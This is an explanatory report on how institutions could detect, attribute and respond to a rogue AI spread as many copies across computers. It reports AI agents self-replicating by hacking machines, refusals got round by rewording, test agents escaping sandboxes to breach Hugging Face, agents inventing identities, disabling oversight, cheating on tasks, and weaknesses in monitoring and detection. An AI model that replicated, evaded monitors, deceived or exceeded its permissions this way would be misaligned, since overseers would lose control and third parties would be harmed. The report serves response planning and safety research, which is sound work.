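# Responding to a rogue AI spread over many computers: what police, counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and military institutions could do

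## What a fragmented rogue AI is and what its copies depend on

A fragmented rogue AI is an AI system outside anyone's control that runs as many copies on many computers, so shutting it down in one place would not stop it. The idea comes from AI safety research. The response would fall to institutions that already deal with dispersed threats: police units that dismantle botnets (large sets of hijacked computers controlled remotely by one operator), cybersecurity teams, counter-terrorism agencies and armed forces.

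A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. The weights do nothing without software to run them. A copy is one running instance of the model, able to act without the others. Its host is the computer or rented server that runs it or stores its weights. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks by itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as having replicated only when it has put its weights, its application code and the software environment they run in onto other machines without human supervision.

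The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and they also disagree about what the term means. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower bar, applying the term as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes people passively ceding control.

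The first wording is the most useful for planning a response, because "extremely costly" and "impossible" call for different preparations. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme on this difference. Someone needs a response plan if regaining control would be extremely costly, but if it would be impossible, only work done before control is lost can help.

Such a plan can aim at containment, which stops copies from spreading and acting even if some survive, or at eradication, which removes every copy, including stored ones that are not running. Gruetzemacher accepts that some copies may survive while the emergency lasts but warns against restoring networks and computers too early, since the threat could then return at nearly its old size. In one hypothetical case, the weights are split across many consumer devices, and a small program monitors the news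 and restarts the system once the authorities relax. Gruetzemacher concedes that a model run this way might be very slow.

Even without such tricks, eradication is hard to prove. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, along with saved intermediate versions, and that nobody has found a way to verify that all of them are gone.

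### Three kinds of copy

What can stop a copy depends mostly on the hardware underneath it.

Large models need data-centre hardware. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, but Barnett notes that a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. The weights of the top openly published models take up about one terabyte, enough to fill thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Such hardware has an owner, who usually rents the space that houses it. Relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, so a handful of companies could shut off many copies of a large model if someone told them which servers to check. Copies on smuggled chips would be harder to shut off, since those chips may not appear in any formal records. The number of chips in smaller countries is also growing fast.

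Small models can run on machines that many more people own. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a model with 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). It needs a single data-centre GPU, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and they judge that it would also fit on a top-end consumer graphics card. No company oversees hosts like these, so responders would have to reach the machines, or their owners, one by one. Hosts are scarce for now because few of the servers exposed to the internet have a suitable GPU, but models are getting smaller and GPUs more common.

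Some agents have no weights of their own. Such an agent is a program that sends requests over the internet to a model on a company's servers, and it stops working when the company cuts it off. This makes it the easiest kind to stop, but it can leave another model running. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could not copy their own weights, which stay with Anthropic and OpenAI, so Air and colleagues had them install an openly downloadable Qwen model on the target machine instead. Cutting off the account would have stopped the agent but not the Qwen model. The Qwen model was weaker, succeeding on the same task in 19% of the runs it did not refuse, against 81% for Opus 4.6.

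### What a copy needs to keep going

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control AI would depend on: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. A system would need all five to operate at global scale, but only some of them to survive in one place. A copy on a hijacked server needs only electricity and a chip with enough memory.

A copy may not need a network to keep running. In Air and colleagues' Palisade Research experiment, each finished copy had its full weights and no outside dependencies. Disconnecting the host from the network would therefore contain such a copy, preventing it from spreading or acting on anything outside the machine, but would not stop it from running.

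Copies that rent their computing power need money and accounts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, divides replication into four domains: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new hardware, and persisting there for long periods. When it tested five frontier models for its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, they could start servers at cloud providers but had trouble with the providers' identity checks on customers. A copy that breaks into its host faces no identity check, and the owner pays for the computing, but the owner may notice the copy and can then shut the computer down.

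Copies also differ in how closely they act together. Those made from the same weights with the same instructions start out alike, and if they stay alike they can divide up work towards one goal. What investigators learn from a captured copy should then hold for the rest. But copies may drift apart, for instance because they rewrite their instructions or retrain themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes an evolutionary argument that copies better at evading detection, earning money or resisting interference will displace the others, though this is a theoretical prediction that has not been observed. If it is right, a partial clean-up would remove the copies that hide badly and let those that hide well take their place. However, copies that have drifted apart are less likely to share a plan, and they may compete for the same hosts.

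### Four adversarial scenarios

Gruetzemacher sorts deliberate resistance by an AI system along two axes, strategic capability and entrenchment (how deeply the system has embedded itself in critical infrastructure).

| | Little entrenched | Deeply entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | *Self-exfiltration window*: the system has just got free and still depends on computers and networks that responders can identify | *Rogue AI*: a sophisticated, power-seeking system that prepares countermeasures and may control money or physical assets |
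| **Low or moderate capability** | *Nuisance rogue*: the system resists shutdown and could do real harm, but is no serious problem to contain | *ARA swarm*: many replicating agents across cloud servers, consumer devices and other small machines |

ARA stands for autonomous replication and adaptation. The swarm is the closest match to a fragmented rogue AI. Each agent is unsophisticated, but the swarm is difficult to deal with because there are many agents, they replicate, and they keep changing how they evade removal. A highly capable system could also fragment. The self-exfiltration window is the short period before it does, when responders might have only a few hosts to deal with.

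The second axis fits the swarm badly. A system built into a power grid is hard to remove because people need the grid, whereas the difficulty with a swarm on home computers is the number of machines, none of which is critical to anything. This matters because Gruetzemacher pairs these scenarios with escalating measures that end in shutting down critical infrastructure, and admits that the intermediate ones assume the system runs on infrastructure the authorities can reach.

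In 2024 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, published a forerunner of the swarm idea, the "rogue replication" threat model. Air and colleagues credit METR with identifying autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

In 2026 METR examined whether agents inside an AI company could set up a "rogue deployment" that ran there without permission. As quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, its researchers concluded that agents from February and March 2026 could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. They added that the risk could increase rapidly. The finding is reassuring about companies but applies poorly to copies on the open internet, because a company owns the data centre it is investigating, whereas police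 would have to trace copies across thousands of private computers they do not own.

### What the replication tests have found

The longest record comes from UK AISI, which tracks the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that success on simplified replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025. UK AISI still thought replication in the real world was unlikely at that time.

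The design of the tests explains both halves of that judgement. RepliBench scores component tasks separately, in a sealed environment, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. UK AISI therefore concludes that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate, but it does not treat success on every task as proof that a model can combine them.

Early experiments with the whole sequence simplified it differently, by giving the models direct access to the target machine from the start. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) reported complete replications, with one model succeeding in 70% of attempts.

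The May 2026 experiment removed that help. Air and colleagues put an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. The agent had to break in, obtain login details, transfer a model's weights (about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model), and get the new copy answering requests. Across more than 1,000 runs, they varied the instructions, the type of flaw and the model. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it did not refuse, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 did in 33% of runs. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was copying its own weights, also succeeded in 33%.

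Some of these figures are higher because they exclude refusals. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of its 124 first-stage runs, so its 19% falls to 7% if all attempts are counted. The refusals may offer little reassurance, though, because rewording the task often got around them, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In the laboratory version, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second target, where the model never refused. At the third target, the model refused 78% of the time and succeeded in 6% of the remaining runs, or about 1% of all attempts. The researchers then set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave the 27-billion-parameter model one prompt. It reached all three targets in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, and the researchers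 ended the run there. They report only this one completed chain and give no success rate for it.

The targets were easy to break into. Each had one easily exploited flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where real web applications rarely keep them. Each also had a GPU large enough for the job, and the agent was given the target's address. The researchers think that finding reachable, vulnerable machines with the right hardware is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. The experiment therefore shows that current models can do the copying once they have broken into a machine, but it is only weak evidence about how a population of copies would spread across the internet.

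Uuk and colleagues, reviewing systems available up to mid-2025, rate the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their weakest grade. They did so because the two studies they assessed, Pan's and the RepliBench paper, had opposing findings. Neither study showed a model sustaining replication unaided through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection. The May 2026 result is stronger, but it does not show this either. None of this research documents a self-sustaining population of copies outside a test, and even the agents that broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an OpenAI evaluation.

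### Whether agents "go rogue" at all

Some critics object to the word "rogue". They argue that an agent that copies itself is pursuing a goal that somebody specified badly, and has not turned against anyone. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes an experiment in which a model given a renewable-energy goal transferred itself to a new server and then denied it to a user. The most prone systems behaved this way 10 to 15% of the time. Sceptics criticised how the researchers had framed the goal.

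A good deal of evidence supports them, and all of it can be explained without a hidden wish for freedom. In one laboratory study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers had told them to reach their goal "at all costs". UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations, according to Air and colleagues. METR's 2026 assessment found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes this to training, in which developers reward agents for convincing them that a problem is solved.

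The objection is probably right about prevention, and it is a reason to spend effort on better goals and better training. It weakens the case for planning a response much less. A developer who finds the faulty instruction can correct the next version, but the correction does not reach copies already running on other people's machines. Those copies occupy the same hosts and need the same chips and power regardless of what started them. People may also release self-replicating agents on purpose, as criminals already do with self-spreading malware, and then it hardly matters what the AI "really" wanted.

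A rogue AI's motive affects which measures work against it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, which may end when somebody breaks the link between the systems involved, from adversarial loss of control, in which the system adapts to each countermeasure. A badly specified goal can produce either. An agent that copies itself only because its task rewards more computing power may do nothing when responders delete a copy, but it may hide the next one if its goal gives it a reason to keep running.

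## Detecting the copies and confirming what they are

Nobody can see all the copies at once. The first signs would reach several organisations separately, and each would see only the part of a copy's activity that involves its own work.

An AI developer can observe an agent most fully while it is still on the developer's servers. There, the developer sees the task the agent received, its written reasoning and every tool it used. It sees none of this once a copy runs elsewhere from its own set of weights.

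Cloud companies see accounts, payments, network traffic and chip use. To them, a copy of a large model would look like a small AI company, because both would upload a very big file and then keep a dozen GPUs busy day and night. Banks would notice only copies that handle money, for instance through a new account that spends everything it receives on server rental. Network operators can see how much data passes between two addresses, but encryption usually hides what the data is. A transfer as large as those in Air and colleagues' experiment would stand out on a home connection but not in a data centre. National cyber agencies mostly depend on reports from others, but they are well placed to notice when several reports describe the same thing.

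Victims may be the first to notice an attack, or may not notice it at all. Hugging Face itself discovered the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model was sorting the company's security alerts, and that the connection between several of them revealed the attack. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed.

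Participants at a May 2026 workshop warned that ordinary network, device and login monitoring may also miss an agent's unauthorised actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An agent with a valid password, for example, can look just like the password's owner.

### Warning indicators and the October practices

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, distinguish an indicator, a behaviour that could in theory signal loss of control, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring. They propose seven indicators:

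- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users, or working on human operators to get round their control.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs through false statements or omissions.
- **Self-preservation:** acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what the operator allowed.
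- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing an unintended goal that caused no trouble in training but does harm in a new situation.
- **Drift:** gradually losing good behaviour over repeated deployments.

Warning levels run from 0 (no indicators observed) to 5 (control has broken down and corrective measures do not work). At Level 1 the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests, and at Level 2 it appears in isolated incidents in real use. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm.

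The indicators are most useful to developers, because outsiders can see traces only of resource acquisition and some kinds of self-preservation. A cloud company, for example, cannot tell whether a customer is scheming. The levels also fit the Hugging Face breach badly, because the agents were in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but did their damage in another company's live systems. A government that tied its response to these levels would need a rule for such cases. Only Level 5 clearly describes a fragmented rogue AI, and a warning at that stage is of little use.

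On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, which helps to protect civilian networks. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits an operator has set on their task. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order requires it.

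The first two practices concern preparation, which means giving agents as little access as possible, building ways to stop them quickly, and rehearsing. The agencies emphasize restricting the copying of model weights and the running of models without monitoring. A fragmented rogue AI would need to do both.

Developers should write down what each agent is allowed to access, then monitor the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, using logs that the agent cannot alter. They should also plant decoys called "canaries", such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires. If anything uses the password, an agent has probably exceeded its permissions.

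When an alarm goes off, the practices are to preserve the evidence, automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Before restarting, developers should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The last three practices cover telling the affected parties, the government and the public.

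This advice is sensible for a laboratory, but it covers only the period before copies spread. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the agencies wrote for AI developers while about half of this year's disclosed incidents reached somebody else. Under the definition, actions directed by an adversary also do not count as uninstructed, so self-copying agents that a criminal released on purpose might never qualify as a control incident, even though responders would have the same copies to find.

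### How long detection took in 2026

The Hugging Face breach is the best-documented case. OpenAI's technical report traces it to a server called Artifactory, which supplied software packages to agents that were supposed to have no other route to the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around this time an OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and disallowed internet access. |
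| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test but advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory. OpenAI finds the intrusion, takes the server offline, blocks the known flaws and resumes cyber tests on 7 July. |
| 8–9 July | Agents get out again by a different route. |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and gain administrator-level access in under 13 hours. |
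| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack that it detected "earlier this week". It does not know whose AI was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Another alarm at OpenAI prompts an investigation, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials. OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and starts containment. |
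| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

Hugging Face detected the attack within about five days of the first command on its servers, but it took nine days to learn whose agents were responsible. An earlier delay at OpenAI mattered more, since OpenAI had traced an alarm to the right test two weeks before the breach. Its report says that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board in early July.

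This part of the story comes largely from OpenAI. The company commissioned an independent analysis from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July.

Finding everything that was running also took time, even in OpenAI's own data centres. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all workloads that used this family of models, but on 29 July the company found and shut down one more saved version.

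UK AISI was much faster. In July it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to win approval. The institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The institute reported the episode publicly on 4 August.

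This was probably quick because UK AISI was watching outgoing data, knew which runs the machines belonged to, and could switch them off without asking anyone. OpenAI also had most of these advantages on 27 June. The clearest difference is that UK AISI stopped the runs almost at once, while OpenAI's staff looked into the alarm and let the run continue. A standing rule to stop first and investigate afterwards would be easy to adopt for test runs, but much harder for a cloud company, whose customers would lose their work.

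The hour also understates the delay, because it starts at detection rather than at the first unsanctioned action. A human maintainer, not UK AISI's monitoring, kept the malicious code out of the open-source project.

The slowest of the three cases involved the Medicare portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI's agents gained access in June, and the company told the Australian government in September, 84 days after the breach by TechRadar's count. That figure includes both the time OpenAI took to discover the access, which better monitoring would shorten, and the time it then took to report it. A legal deadline would shorten only the reporting time. In another case, a failure of monitoring alone left a model's fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police undetected for 72 days.

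### What organisations must report

Most reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they do little about slow discovery.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A copy running quietly on a rented server might fit neither category.

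New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, allowing five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. That case is closer to a fragmented rogue AI than anything the California law describes.

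In the October practices, US federal agencies ask developers to meet any existing duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, and to voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that a Senate bill would require the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

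The other organisations could meet their reporting duties without ever mentioning AI. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, cloud companies must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, but a rogue copy that pays its bills and disrupts nothing does not count as an incident for the cloud company. American banks generally have 30 days to report a suspicious transaction to the financial-crime authorities. None of these laws requires a company to report a customer because it suspects the customer is an AI. A government that wants early warning would have to add that duty and name one office to receive the reports.

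### Why most alarms would be false

More reporting would also produce many false alarms. Suppose that cloud companies have 100 million accounts between them, that rogue copies run 1,000 of these, and that a detector catches 99% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would flag 990 rogue accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

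The detector is good, but copies are so rare that even a tiny error rate among innocent accounts produces far more false alarms than real ones. With 10 copies instead of 1,000, about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. Anthropic's review found three cases of a related problem in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, which suggests that such rarity is realistic, at least for that problem.

Suspending every account that triggered an alarm would cut off about 100 innocent customers for every copy. Investigating the accounts by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 100 analysts working eight-hour days about three weeks. By then, copies that spread as fast as those in Air and colleagues' experiment would have moved to other computers.

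A second check makes the detector usable if it relies on different evidence. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real copies and wrongly confirms 0.1% of the innocent accounts. About 940 copies and 100 innocent customers would remain, so nine alarms in ten would be real, but responders would miss about 60 copies instead of 10. If the second check also looked for heavy GPU use, it would flag many of the same small AI companies again, and the improvement would mostly disappear.

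Several second checks are possible:

- **Comparing files.** A cloud company could compare the digital fingerprint of a stored file with that of the rogue model's weights. This would work very well for a stolen, unpublished model, which no innocent customer should have. It would work badly for an openly published model such as Qwen, which many customers run legitimately, and responders would have to look for the agent's own software and instructions instead. Even a small change to the weights also changes the fingerprint.
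- **Asking the customer.** If a copy has hijacked an account, the real owner can say so. If the copy opened the account itself, the company can demand proof of identity, which models struggled to provide in UK AISI's 2025 tests. An exchange of messages is not enough, given that an agent in the July runs invented people to vouch for it.
- **Using canaries.** An account that tries a decoy password has done something that almost no innocent customer would do. This check produces few false alarms but catches only copies that happen to find the decoy.

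The first of these requires looking inside a customer's machine, so the company needs permission in its contract or a legal order. Arranging either for 100,000 accounts during an emergency would be difficult, which is a good reason to settle the matter beforehand.

### Telling a copy from a criminal who uses AI

Even after confirming an alarm, responders may be unsure what they have found. Hugging Face could tell from the start that an AI agent had attacked it, because the intruder had carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived environments, but it didn't know which model was involved or whether a person was directing it. Its disclosure of 16 July reasonably but wrongly treated the intruder as an attacker using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly published one.

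The agents' behaviour gave a clue to what they were. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to the test they were taking, which few criminals would want. This kind of clue would not help identify a copy that steals money or computing power to keep itself running, since criminals want those too.

OpenAI and Hugging Face settled the matter by comparing their records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The companies had been in contact three days earlier without making the connection. A victim that sees signs of an AI agent should therefore send the server names, accounts and stolen credentials to the major developers straight away and ask each to search its logs.

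Responders also need to find out where the model is running. The agents controlled Hugging Face's servers through a small script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds, while the models ran on OpenAI's computers. Deleting the script would have cleaned a server but not stopped the agents. If a suspicious machine has no model weights and no GPU, it is probably a relay, and investigators should follow its connections to find the model.

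Developers' logs will not help with a copy that runs on its own weights, so investigators would have to capture a host, preserve its memory and read the instructions the copy was following. They would also look for signs that a person is involved, such as new orders arriving from outside or earnings going to someone's account. The copy's explanation of its actions may be false, so they should not rely on it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recommends checking such explanations against tool logs, network records and the accounts of the people affected.

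Analysing those records may require AI. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an openly published model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Response teams should have such a model installed and tested in advance.

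Even a captured copy may not reveal whether a person is behind it. Orders from outside would be strong evidence that someone is, but finding none would prove little, because a criminal could release the copies and never contact them again. Police would want to know who did it, and whether a state or a terrorist group was involved, but they can start removing the copies before they find out.

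## Deciding who did it, who leads and under what law

Whether a government should retaliate, whom it should ask for help and which legal powers it can use all depend on who or what is responsible. In 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, ran an exercise to see how a president's senior advisers might make such decisions while the culprit was still unknown.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who needed no preparation. They acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis.

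The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

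In every run the players tried to work out who was responsible, because the best response to one suspect would rule out the best response to another:

- **China:** Players regarded the attack as an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists:** Players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
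- **A rogue AI:** Players wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. Players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, which would be right whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures could still do harm. Isolating a data centre, for instance, also cuts off all its innocent customers.

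The responses conflict more on some measures than on others. Sending warships towards Taiwan would make Chinese help very unlikely, whereas telephoning Beijing would do relatively little harm even if China turned out to be guilty. Wrongly blaming China is also the worse mistake, because the president would lose an essential partner and might start a war, whereas wrongly suspecting an AI would lose time and perhaps a military advantage. It therefore makes sense to start with measures that are sensible whoever is responsible, and to demand much stronger evidence for retaliating than for isolating a server. That restraint may be hard to maintain, since players who feared further attacks leaned towards more aggressive measures.

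A tabletop exercise can show what decision-makers would want to know and where their preferred measures conflict, but not whether those measures would work or how likely the events are. RAND's scenario also made attribution easier than it would probably be in practice, because the organisers told the players the answer after a week. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days to attribute the July breach, even though they held most of the records. The players also had to act because 26 people had died in the scenario, whereas copies that quietly rent servers might never come before the real committee.

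Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places in the exercise, and one run had only a single current or former official. Smith and colleagues say the officials came from the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. They do not name the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which would lead much of the response to a real cyber incident, although both have intelligence offices whose staff may have been counted under the intelligence agencies. Four groups of such different players still ran into the same conflict, which is fairly good evidence that a real committee would as well. The exercise is much weaker evidence for any particular measure.

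A smaller dispute about attribution arose in Washington in November 2026, after a week of outages at airlines, banks and Microsoft. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress on 18 November that maintenance and technical changes had caused separate failures, not a coordinated attack. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called this "too coincidental" and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge it by 1 December. If politicians can disagree this much about outages, they may well disagree about a rogue AI for longer than a week, so a response plan has to work while they still disagree.

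### Which law applies

The legal powers a government can use also depend on who was responsible. The table shows how the main legal frameworks would apply in the United States.

| Frame | Who leads | What it allows | What fails if no person is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crime** | FBI and federal prosecutors | Searching and seizing computers, arresting suspects | Hacking laws punish people who act knowingly or intentionally, and there is nobody to arrest |
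| **Accident** | The developer and the owners of the hosts, with help from CISA | Technical help, lawsuits for damages | The developer may be unknown or unable to stop the copies, and host owners may refuse help |
| **Terrorism** | FBI, with intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center | Wider surveillance, sanctions on groups and their funders | The legal definition requires an apparent aim to intimidate people or coerce a government |
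| **Armed attack** | The president and the Pentagon | Military force and military cyber operations | There is no enemy state to deter, and the hosts may be in friendly countries |
| **Public emergency** | The president, or a state's governor | Special powers that legislators have tied to a declared emergency | Few of these powers were written with self-copying software in mind |

Responders would probably start with criminal law, because early on they can rarely rule out that a person is behind the copies. Police can get a search warrant without naming a suspect, as long as a judge agrees that the place probably contains evidence of a crime. But if investigators establish that nobody released the copies on purpose and nobody directs them, the owner of a computer running a copy could argue that there was no crime to investigate, which would leave the police with weaker powers than they had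 at the start. Legislators could prevent this by allowing courts to order the software's removal based on what it does, regardless of who sent it.

Recent US measures have the same weakness, because they name human opponents. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme that would let approved companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs*. Officials from the Justice Department and Homeland Security must coordinate before approving an operation, and they may not approve one that they expect to cause deaths or amount to a use of force. The companies could be useful against copies abroad, but copies with no person behind them are not a criminal organisation. The Justice Department also set up an AI task force on 5 November. Its targets are foreign states, international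 criminal groups, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Clayton favours holding the developer responsible. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He was reacting to tests in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The government told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat.

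This works when everyone knows who the developer is and the developer still controls the agents. It works much less well for copies of an openly published model that a stranger has modified. The original developer may have no more access to those copies than the police do, and suing the developer would compensate victims without removing the copies.

The categories of terrorism and armed attack fit only some cases. A copy of the AI that steals computing power for itself may disable a hospital and kill people without trying to intimidate anyone. Calling the event an armed attack also raises the question of whether a government may use force on another country's territory when that country did nothing wrong.

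An emergency declaration fits best, because a government can base it on the harm without first establishing who caused it. However, in the United States a declaration mainly activates powers in other laws, which have their own conditions. For example, the law behind most US economic sanctions requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, so it would be an awkward basis for acting against copies of an American model on American home computers. Emergency powers are also easy to abuse, so the case for using them is much stronger if they expire quickly and a court can review them.

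A government can use several legal frameworks at once. For example, police could search host computers under criminal law while ministers use emergency powers to keep hospitals running. But the government can't easily give courts, allies and the public conflicting accounts of who is responsible. It should therefore say early on that the cause is unknown and choose powers that don't depend on knowing it.

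### Who leads in the United States

The basic division of roles comes from the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) on cyber incidents, known as PPD-41. The directive defines a cyber incident as any event on a computer network that endangers computers, the systems they control or the information on them. The definition does not require a human culprit, so it would cover a rogue AI that breaks into computers, though it fits a copy of the AI on a rented server less well.

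For significant incidents, meaning those likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety, the directive assigns a lead agency to each of three jobs:

- **Investigation.** The FBI gathers evidence, establishes who is responsible, links related incidents and looks for ways to disrupt the attacker.
- **Help to victims.** The Department of Homeland Security, whose work in this area CISA now does, helps organisations protect their systems and identifies others at risk.
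- **Intelligence support.** The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) builds a shared picture of the threat and points out what is still unknown.

The agencies meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can include companies and foreign partners. Senior White House committees can order that a group be formed, and two of the agencies concerned can request one. The government must form one if the incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

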